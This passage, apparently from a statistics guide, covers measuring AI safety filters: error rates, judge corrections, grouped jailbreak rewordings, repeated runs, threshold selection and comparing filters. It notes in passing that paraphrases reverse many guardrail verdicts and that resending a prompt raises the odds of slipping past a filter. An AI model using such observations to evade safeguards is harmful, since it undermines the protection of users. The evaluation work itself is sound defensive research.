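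Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled harmless. The harmless labels are all correct, but 100 of the prompts labeled harmful are really harmless. The filter flags 810 of the 900 truly harmful prompts, 50 of the 100 mislabeled ones, and 20 of the 1,000 prompts correctly labeled harmless.

| | Benchmark labels | Apparent errors rechecked | Everything rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
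| Catch rate | 86% | 90.5% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Rechecking only the apparent errors relabels as harmless the 50 mislabeled prompts that the filter passed, but the 50 that it wrongly flagged still count as catches. Medical statisticians call this discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect reference standards, notes that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The FDA suggests applying the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates for the sampling.

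### Labeling a small test by hand

A team with 180 prompts can have people label every one.

1. Write the policy first, with examples on both sides of each difficult line.
2. Have two qualified people label each prompt independently. They shouldn't see the filter's verdict, the prompt's source or each other's answers.
3. Give every disagreement to another expert, who also doesn't know the filter's verdict.
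4. Have that expert relabel a random sample of the agreements. If many change, the first two labelers share a misunderstanding and need a clearer policy.
5. Keep a separate label for prompts that remain disputed, and report the rates with and without them.

*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a similar category in a filter's training data, "Borderline", for samples with split votes. Suppose the experts in the running test can't agree on how to label six of the 60 harmful prompts, and the filter caught four of those six. It then caught 53 of the 54 clear cases (98%), compared with 57 of all 60 (95%). Readers can use whichever figure suits their purpose.

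### Correcting a judge with known error rates

Hand labeling thousands of messages is expensive. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct for a test's errors when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges.

Let θ be the true share of harmful messages, q₁ the share of harmful messages that the judge recognizes, and q₀ the share of harmless messages that it correctly passes. The judge will call a share p harmful, where

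p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 messages and calls 13.5% of them harmful. On a separate calibration set labeled by people, the judge flagged 90% of the 100 harmful messages and passed 95% of the 100 harmless ones. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this estimate becomes unstable if the judge is hardly better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

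The uncertainty comes from both sets of messages. With n judged messages, and m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones in the calibration set, the approximate variance is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment, and their interval for this example runs from about 4% to 14%. Nearly all of its width comes from the 100 harmless calibration messages. If people had instead ignored the judge, labeled 200 randomly chosen messages, and found 20 harmful ones, the Wilson interval would have been narrower, from 6.6% to 14.9%. Drawing the calibration messages at random, instead of taking 100 of each kind, would make the two methods' intervals about equally wide.

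To get a catch rate, the team can apply the correction separately to the messages the filter flagged and those it passed. Suppose the filter flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 messages, and the judge calls 815 of those harmful, along with 535 of the other 9,000. By the judge's labels, the filter caught 815 of 1,350 harmful messages, or 60%. After correction, it caught 900 of 1,000, or 90%, because most of the 535 apparent misses were the judge's false alarms.

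The corrected figure is sensitive, though, to small changes in the judge's pass rate on harmless messages. If that rate is 96% instead of 95%, the filter's corrected catch rate is 82%, and if it is 94%, the formula gives 100%. Measuring the judge's pass rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 human-labeled harmless messages. The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on messages the filter flags and messages it doesn't. The correction methods compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* all performed poorly when a test and its reference tended to err on the same cases.

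### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. People label a random sample of the same messages the judge labeled, and the gap between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

estimate = judge's rate on all messages + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose people find 9% of 200 sampled messages harmful, and the judge calls 12.5% of the same 200 harmful. The judge's overall rate of 13.5% then becomes 13.5% − 3.5%, or 10%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its labels predict the human ones poorly. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

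effective labels = n / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) )

Here n is the number of human labels, N the number of judged messages, and ρ the correlation between the human and judge labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.56, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 440 human labels alone. This is a much larger gain than the Rogan-Gladen correction gave with the same judge.

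Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. He recommends collecting at least 30 human labels per system from a random sample and tuning the judge's prompt on separate data. Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels in such a small sample calls for caution, because the method would then assume that the judge never makes mistakes. In the essay example, the corrected test found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of which essays had human scores, the test found a significant difference 5% of the time, as it should.

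Prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set drawn at random from the traffic. If the set has a different share of harmful messages from the traffic, the estimate is biased. The Rogan-Gladen estimate avoids this bias as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues showed this in simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen for that reason. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a team that can sample its own traffic at random, but a team that has only an older calibration set enriched with harmful examples needs Rogan-Gladen.

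### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only has to show that failures are rarer than some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a small human-labeled set with a large judge-labeled one. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above α, and certifies the system only if the data make that implausible.

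The human labels give estimates of T, the share of failures that the judge recognizes, and F, the share of acceptable results that it wrongly calls failures. A system exactly at the limit would have a judged failure rate of

α′ = F + (T − F)α

With 5% as the accepted risk of certifying a bad system, the judged failure rate must fall below

α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − α)² F(1 − F)/m₀ )

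where n is the number of judged results, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labeled failures and acceptable results. For a limit of 25%, a judge with T = 90% and F = 10% would call 30% of results failures at the limit. With 10,000 judged results and 100 human labels, 20 of them failures, the threshold is about 25%. That corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 19%, so the system needs a fair margin to pass.

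The test assumes that both sets are independent random samples from the same population, that the judge is better than chance, and that the human labels are correct. Feng and colleagues tried it on toxicity classifiers with two public datasets of comments, and on a language model's answers to prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The test kept wrongful certifications near the intended 5%. With good judges, it also certified acceptable systems more often than a test on the human labels alone, but prediction-powered methods usually did better still. None of these methods matched an "oracle" version given the judge's exact error rates, so much of the lost power comes from estimating those rates.

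Feng and colleagues describe the 5% guarantee as holding in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of human-labeled failures. If 2% of results are failures, 100 human-labeled results will include about two failures, far too few to estimate T. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson limits as a possible remedy.

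### When human labels alone are better

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with a Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming an unlimited supply of judged messages. For a judge equally accurate on both kinds of message, their condition gives these minimum accuracies.

| True share of harmful messages | Accuracy the judge needs |
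|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% |

For rare harms, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the rate it is measuring. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* sets a similarly strict condition. A judge that detects 90% of failures helps show that a 2% failure rate is below a 5% limit only if it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 200 acceptable results.

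Prediction-powered inference tolerates judge errors better, but it also gains little when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful and the judge is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless ones, ρ² is 0.14, and 200 human labels combined with the judge give about as much precision as 230 human labels alone. The running test has no large pool of unlabeled prompts, so a judge would not help there.

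## Test prompts that resemble each other, and repeated runs

The intervals for the catch rate treat the team's 60 harmful prompts as independent draws. But teams that are short of harmful examples often make more by rewording each request, translating it or putting it into several jailbreak templates. A filter that misses a request in one wording will often miss it in another, so a second wording adds less evidence than a new request would.

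### How much a rewording adds

Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts, made from 10 requests in 10 wordings each, and the filter catches 95 of them. If the filter gave every wording of a request the same verdict, the team would have only ten pieces of evidence. If its verdicts on different wordings were unrelated, the team would have 100. The intraclass correlation, r, shows where a test lies between these extremes:

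r = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Here each request is a group. With n prompts in groups of B, two more formulas turn r into a sample size:

design effect = 1 + r(B − 1)

effective sample size = n / design effect

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the observed rate. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9, or 3.7, and the 100 prompts count as about 27. Using 27 instead of 100 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for the catch rate from 89% to 98% to about 80% to 99%. Adding more wordings would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of requests divided by r, which is 33 here.

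Rewordings add some information, because filters are sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and checked whether six open guardrail models changed their verdicts. Depending on the guardrail model, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with less than 1% of those it had confidently scored as safe. The experiment paraphrased responses, not prompts, but it suggests that r for rewordings is usually well below 1.

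Published values of r for safety filters are hard to find, so this section uses tests of other abilities as a guide. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors that allow for grouping with ones that ignore it. The squared ratio of the first to the second is the design effect. *Who Gets Named*, a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured r directly. The other values of r below are calculated from Miller's ratios and average group sizes.

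| Test | What forms a group | Items per group | r | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, reading | Questions on one passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| *Who Gets Named* (2026) | Answers to one prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| MGSM, mathematics | One problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| DROP, reading | Questions on one passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |

The translated mathematics problems are closest to a set of reworded prompts, and their r is close to the 0.3 in the example. In the *Who Gets Named* study, 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

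### The extra cost of having few groups

The calculation above still makes the interval too narrow, because it treats the variation between requests as known when the team has estimated it from only ten. Anglin corrects for this by replacing the normal distribution's 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution, which is larger when there are few groups. With m groups, the adjusted effective sample size is

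n / design effect × (1.96 / t)²

where t has m − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten groups, t is 2.26, so the 27 prompts shrink to 20 and the interval widens to between 77% and 99%.

The same correction applies to the running test if its prompts are related. If the 60 harmful prompts were 20 requests in three wordings each, with r at 0.3, they would count as about 33 independent prompts. The interval would widen from 86% to 98% to between 82% and 99%.

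If the filter caught all 100 prompts, applying the rule of three to an effective sample of 27 would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 11%. Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in exact binomial formulas, which require a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model. This model draws each request's miss rate from a beta distribution and calculates the chance of the results in each group. With r fixed at 0.3, its one-sided 95% limit is 6.8%. The 11% limit was therefore too cautious, but ignoring the grouping would have given 3%. The effective sample size and the beta-binomial model both require the team to assume a value for r, since a test without misses has no variation from which to estimate it.

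### Which methods work on grouped data

Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's writing than on others', with r about 0.1. She drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with either about 3 or about 30 texts each. With about 30 texts per person, Agresti-Coull intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. In groups that large, even a small r makes the design effect about 4, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be.

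She also tested two bootstraps that account for the grouping of texts by person. The cluster bootstrap draws people at random, with repeats, and keeps all the texts of each person drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws people at random, then redraws texts at random within each person. Both versions below include an imaginary extra person with one success and one failure.

| Method, with 20 people and about 30 texts each | Coverage of 95% intervals |
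|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull with effective sample size and t correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

With about 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap reached roughly 95% and the hierarchical bootstrap was consistently higher, so Anglin prefers the cluster bootstrap for groups this small. For larger groups, she recommends the adjusted formulas, or the hierarchical bootstrap for F1.

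The job site Indeed reached a different conclusion on its engineering blog in 2026. Its simulations had 100 to 400 inputs, each run up to five times. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was about 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's was about 99% because its intervals were roughly 30% wider. The two results are compatible because redrawing within groups counts the variation there twice, which makes intervals too wide when there are many groups. When there are only 20 large groups, the cluster bootstrap's intervals are too narrow, and the extra width happens to roughly correct this. A test built from a few requests in many wordings is more like Anglin's simulation than Indeed's.

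Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tested on small grouped samples, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage. Miller's grouped standard errors gave too little coverage. They did not test Anglin's adjusted formulas, and this simulation, like their main one, favours the Bayesian method because it uses that method's own priors. Their default prior gives values of r below 0.1 a probability of only about one in 8,000, so a team that expects a weak correlation would need to change it or accept intervals that may be too wide.

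### Where related prompts come from

Wordings and translations are easy to recognise as groups. Others are easier to overlook:

- **Templates.** Ten jailbreak templates applied to ten requests give 100 prompts that form groups in two ways, since the filter may fail on a template or on a request. The formula above handles one grouping at a time. A simple precaution is to calculate the interval both ways and report the wider one, although even that can be too narrow if both groupings matter.
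- **Conversations.** Successive turns share a topic, a user and most of their text. If the filter judges each turn separately, the conversation is the group.
- **Red-teamers.** A person hired to attack the filter tends to reuse what works. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred attempts, each adjusted in light of the last, as one trial. An independent repetition would need a new operator, starting from scratch.
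- **Near-duplicates.** Public collections copy from one another, so two sources may contain the same request with minor edits.

The team should record where each prompt came from when collecting it. If that information is lost, the team can search for shared phrases, or group prompts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are close together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* combines this kind of automatic grouping with a Bayesian model and applies the method to tests of resistance to attacks. Someone should still read the groups, because prompts on the same topic can test a filter in quite different ways.

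Related prompts don't always require a correction. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, instead of choosing people first, the ordinary intervals had about the right coverage even though many people contributed several texts. You can therefore use the ordinary formulas for claims about a product's traffic if you sample individual messages at random, but not if you sample users and include all their messages.

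### Estimating the correlation

With equal groups, the team can estimate r from the catch rate in each group. Let S be the variance of these rates across the groups (dividing by the number of groups minus one), and let W be the average of rate × (1 − rate) within the groups, multiplied by B/(B − 1). Then

r = (B × S − W) / (B × S + (B − 1) × W)

The same 95 catches out of 100 can give very different answers.

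| Where the five misses fall | Estimated r | Effective sample size, before the t correction |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of five requests | Below 0, treated as 0 | 100 |
| Four in one request, one in another | 0.25 | 30 |
| All in one request | 0.44 | 20 |

An estimate based on five misses is very rough, and moving one miss changes it considerably. A team with few groups should also calculate the interval using a plausible value from similar tests, such as 0.3, and treat an estimate of zero with suspicion.

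It should estimate r separately for harmful and harmless prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why pooling is misleading when a language model judges the same item repeatedly. An accurate judge accepts nearly all the correct items and few of the incorrect ones, and pooling the two groups counts this difference as correlation within items.

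The estimate also holds only for the filter's verdicts at one threshold. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations with the threshold at the median score and about 621 with it at the 95th percentile. If the team changes its threshold, it needs a new estimate.

Adding new requests to a planned test set narrows the interval more than adding new wordings of the same requests. In Anglin's example of 400 labeled texts, with r at 0.1 and a rate of 90%, the interval extends 4.3 points each way if the texts come in groups of 10, and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50.

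### Running the filter more than once

Some filters give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next. This happens when a language model writes out its reasoning with some randomness before it decides. Small differences in hardware or in how a server batches requests can have the same effect. The team can run every prompt several times, but the results then form groups, one for each prompt.

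*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions were sampled. Running each question more times reduces only prediction noise. The table shows how many prompts, run once each, would give the same precision as 60 prompts run repeatedly, where r is the correlation between runs on the same prompt.

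| r between runs | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 167 | 250 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 114 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 71 | 74 | 75 |
| 1 (always the same verdict) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose the team runs its 60 harmful prompts ten times each and the filter catches 570 of the 600 attempts. Treating these as 600 independent prompts gives an interval from 93% to 96%. If r is 0.8, the 600 attempts count as only 73 independent prompts, and the interval runs from 87% to 98%, hardly narrower than after one run. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, with a small pilot to check whether they are worthwhile.

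The team should test the filter as the product will use it. Taking the majority verdict of several runs measures a different filter unless the product does the same. In Indeed's simulation, single runs were right 70% of the time, but intervals built from the majority verdict of three runs contained 70% only 6.7% of the time. Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting just to make the results more consistent, because this can also change the average score.

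Repeated runs can also show what happens when an attacker resends a prompt. One filter might catch each harmful prompt 95% of the time, while another always catches 57 of the 60 and never catches the other three. Both have a catch rate of 95%. If runs are independent, an attacker who sends the same prompt ten times has a 40% chance of getting it past the first filter at least once. Resending a prompt doesn't help against the second filter, but three of the prompts get through every time. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) develops intervals for this kind of repeated-attempt rate from a few trials per prompt, though the intervals rely on large-sample approximations.

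A report therefore has to state whether it counts prompts or runs. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where the test was of the model itself rather than a filter. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from these figures. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to be counted, that share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

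### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Repeating the test enough times can establish benchmark accuracy but not generalized accuracy. Claims about a safety filter nearly always depend on generalized accuracy, since future users will send different prompts from those in the test.

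For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model. Applied to a filter, a simple version would be

log odds of a catch = overall level + effect of the prompt

To fit the model, an evaluator assumes that the prompt effects follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. The filter's expected catch rate on new prompts is its average catch rate over that distribution. The evaluator can also add an effect for the request or the template.

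Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but NIST notes that this gain depends on additional assumptions about the data. Simple averages gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, so a team that runs 60 unrelated prompts once each can keep its Wilson interval.

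The model can also help show whether to add questions or runs. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their answers to the same table question were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help relatively more for the table set, and adding runs would help relatively more for the fallacy set.

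With tens of items, the mixed model is a poor choice for the main result. NIST's summary gives no minimum number, but *Sample size issues in multilevel logistic regression models*, a simulation study of closely related models, found substantial bias with 30 groups of five when the differences between groups were small. With 50 groups, the bias was generally below 5%. The problem is harder with a good filter because it makes so few errors, and three misses among 60 prompts are very little evidence of how prompt effects are distributed. If each prompt also has only one verdict and no related prompts, the model can't separate the prompt's effect from chance. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for grouped data from the UK AI Security Institute. Priors can keep such a model stable in a small sample, but the result then depends heavily on the priors.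 For ten requests in ten wordings, the Wilson interval with both of Anglin's corrections is easier to calculate and check.

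## Setting the threshold and comparing filters

The intervals so far are valid only if the team chose its filter and threshold before seeing the test results. Teams often try several thresholds or filters on the test set and report the best score, which on average overestimates the chosen filter's true performance.

### Why the best-looking threshold flatters the filter

Suppose the invented filter flags every prompt that scores above 0.50, which gives the same 57 catches in 60 harmful prompts and 3 false alarms in 120 harmless ones. The team sees that two of the three missed prompts scored 0.48 and 0.47, and that no harmless prompt scored between 0.46 and 0.50. It lowers the threshold to 0.46, which raises the catch rate to 59 out of 60 with no extra false alarms. The test shows no extra false alarms only because 120 harmless prompts leave gaps in the range of scores. In real traffic, some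 harmless messages will score between 0.46 and 0.50, so the lower threshold will cause more false alarms.

Searching over all possible thresholds selects one where, by chance, few harmless prompts score just above it and few harmful ones just below it. This tends to make both error rates look lower than they are.

In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) measured the effect by simulating medical tests. They chose each threshold to maximize the Youden index, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 patients typically reported about 90% for both, and studies with 200 patients about 86%. For a filter, the 40-patient result corresponds to reporting a false-alarm rate of about 10% when the true rate is 16%. Three alternative, more robust ways of choosing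 the threshold reduced the bias, but performed worse when their assumptions about the scores were wrong.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with real answers to a depression questionnaire. They treated 44,503 people from 100 studies as the whole population, drew 1,000 samples of each size from it, and used the Youden index to choose the best threshold in each sample. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

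| People in the sample | Sensitivity, best threshold in the sample | Specificity, best threshold in the sample | Sensitivity, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The best threshold for detecting depression in the whole population was 8 points, but in samples of 100 people the apparent best ranged from 2 to 21. Sensitivity was inflated most because only a tenth of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases. Harmful prompts are usually scarce in safety tests too, so a team that tunes its threshold on the test set should expect the catch rate to be inflated most.

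### A 1% false-alarm rate from 100 harmless prompts

Many papers report the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. This makes filters easier to compare, but with 100 harmless prompts, 1% allows only one false alarm. The evaluator therefore sets the threshold just above the second-highest score among the harmless prompts and measures the catch rate there. If the highest-scoring prompt had been an ordinary one instead, the threshold would have dropped to just above the original third-highest score, and the catch rate might have risen by several percentage points.

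By the same reasoning as for NVIDIA's perplexity threshold, the true false-alarm rate at such a threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 99. Its mean is 2%, twice the advertised rate, and its middle 95% runs from 0.24% to 5.4%. To see how this affects the catch rate, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and that the filter's true catch rate is 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

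| Harmless prompts used | False alarms allowed | True false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold | True catch rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24% to 5.4% | 79% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% | 86% to 94% |

These ranges come only from random variation in which harmless prompts the evaluator drew. A Wilson interval for the catch rate doesn't include this uncertainty, because it treats the threshold as fixed.

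Another option is to fit a curve to the highest scores among harmless examples and extrapolate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* applies ten methods to antibody tests, with target specificities of 95% and 99.5%. It draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Extrapolating this way uses more than one score, but it depends on the curve having the right shape beyond the data.

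### Setting the threshold on one set and testing on another

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate validation set, freeze it, and run the filter once on the test set. If the team wants a particular false-alarm rate, the validation set needs only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect, so the team can keep all 60 harmful prompts for the test. It might take 1,000 harmless messages from its traffic, set the threshold so that the filter flags five of them, and measure both error rates on the original 180 prompts.

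Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, went further and drew the validation and test data from different kinds of prompt. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe's threshold minimized a weighted average of error rates on the validation data, in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of misses. The ordinary harmless prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, whereas those in the test set were all about coding. The test also included long documents, jailbreaks and other material that, by the paper's main description, played no part in setting the threshold. (A table of sample sizes does list validation examples for some of it.)

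This design exposed failures that separate tuning would have hidden. At one frozen threshold, one probe wrongly flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long ones. A separate threshold for the long prompts would have made their false-alarm rate look acceptable, even though a deployed probe with a single threshold would have blocked most long requests. A validation set that differs from the test set is less suitable when a team needs to hit a precise false-alarm rate, in which case the validation prompts should resemble the product's traffic as closely as possible.

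Researchers can also choose the weights after seeing results. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a fifth of their final weight, then raised it once after finding that the probes missed far too much. They publish both versions, which rank the filters differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a filter, has the lowest overall error with the final weights but comes eighth with the original ones, although its classifications are the same in both.

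*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections, criticizes evaluations that tune the threshold separately for each dataset or don't disclose it. Its main results use one threshold for 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 prompts in total. At that threshold, the filter catches 95.4% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The report is inconsistent about where the threshold came from. In one passage, it comes from a search over the same held-out predictions that produced the main results, and in another, it comes from separate validation data. Even if the threshold was chosen on the held-out predictions, choosing a single threshold for so many prompts can't inflate the overall result much.

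The report's comparisons with competitors are more open to question. Goehausen and Sousa reset their filter's threshold on each benchmark to match a competitor's published false-alarm rate, using the same prompts that they then score. Matching false-alarm rates is fair in principle, because otherwise a filter can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall. But Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the test prompts is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates their results.

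| Benchmark | Prompts | F1 at the shared threshold | F1 after resetting the threshold | Best competitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 125 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| ILION-Bench | 400 | 74.6% | 83.6% | 85.2% |

On BIPIA, the reset turns a deficit of 7.8 points into a lead of 3.9. Part of this gain may be real, since the shared threshold was evidently too strict for these prompts. However, the report's comparison with the best competitors includes a reset result only if it beats the result at the shared threshold, so readers don't see the cases where the reset made the filter's results worse. The report's separate comparison with one company, Lakera, does include such a case.

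### The best of twenty equal filters

Choosing the filter with the best score inflates that score, just as choosing the best threshold does. Suppose a team tests 20 filters on 50 harmful prompts, and each filter has a true catch rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best filter will catch about 48.5 of the 50 on average, or 97%, and the worst will catch about 81%. The results would look like a clear ranking even though the filters are equally good, and the winner would catch only about 90% of new harmful prompts.

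The expected best score follows from the binomial distribution. If F(k) is the chance that one filter catches k prompts or fewer, the chance that all 20 do so is F(k)²⁰, and therefore

expected best = 50 − [ F(0)²⁰ + F(1)²⁰ + … + F(49)²⁰ ]

With five filters instead of 20, the best score would average 95%, and with 100 filters it would average 99%. Testing on more prompts reduces this inflation. With 200 prompts, the best score of 20 filters would average about 94%. Real filters tend to miss the same hard prompts, so their scores vary together and the inflation is usually smaller than in this calculation.

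Developers may also compare versions of a single filter. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation data. For one design, that version had a weighted error of 4.5% on the test data, while the best version on the test data had 2.2%. A developer who used the test data to choose would have reported about half the error. Some versions may be better than others, so the difference may not all be luck.

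They also produced about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They believe a large early improvement came partly from "climbing randomness", and the final designs improved less on the test data than the validation scores had suggested. Choosing designs on a separate validation set keeps the test result unbiased, but repeated use inflates the validation scores.

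Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two filters in a weighted average and chose the weights that let through the fewest attacks in the test set itself. For the best pair, equal weights did almost as well, so tuning the weights can't have inflated that pair's result much. When a choice like this affects the result more, the team should retest the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

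### Two filters on the same prompts

Suppose filter A catches 92 of 100 harmful prompts and filter B catches 86 of the same 100. To judge whether A is really better, the team needs to know which prompts each filter caught.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 83 | 9 | 92 |
| A misses | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The 83 prompts that both filters caught and the five that both missed don't favor either filter. All the evidence is in the 12 disagreements, of which A won nine. If the filters were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 12 tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as 9 to 3. There are 2¹², or 4,096, possible sequences. Nine or more heads occur in 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of them, and nine or more tails in another 299, so

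p = 2 × 299 / 4,096 = 0.146

Equally good filters would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better, and it doesn't show that the filters are equal. If A is really right in three quarters of the disagreements, the team would need roughly 250 harmful prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Because counts come in whole numbers, the exact test is somewhat too cautious. Arawjo recommends a variant called the mid-p test for fewer than 100 prompts, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives p = 0.09. For the size of the difference, he recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying a Wald formula for paired results. With b prompts that only A catches and c that only B catches, let u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The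 interval is

u − v ± 1.96 × √( (u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2) )

In the example, the interval for A's advantage runs from −1.2 to 13.0 percentage points. In Arawjo's simulations, the method used to calculate this interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired results.

The two totals alone don't determine the p-value. All three rows below describe filters that catch 92 and 86 of the same 100 prompts.

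| Only A catches | Only B catches | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

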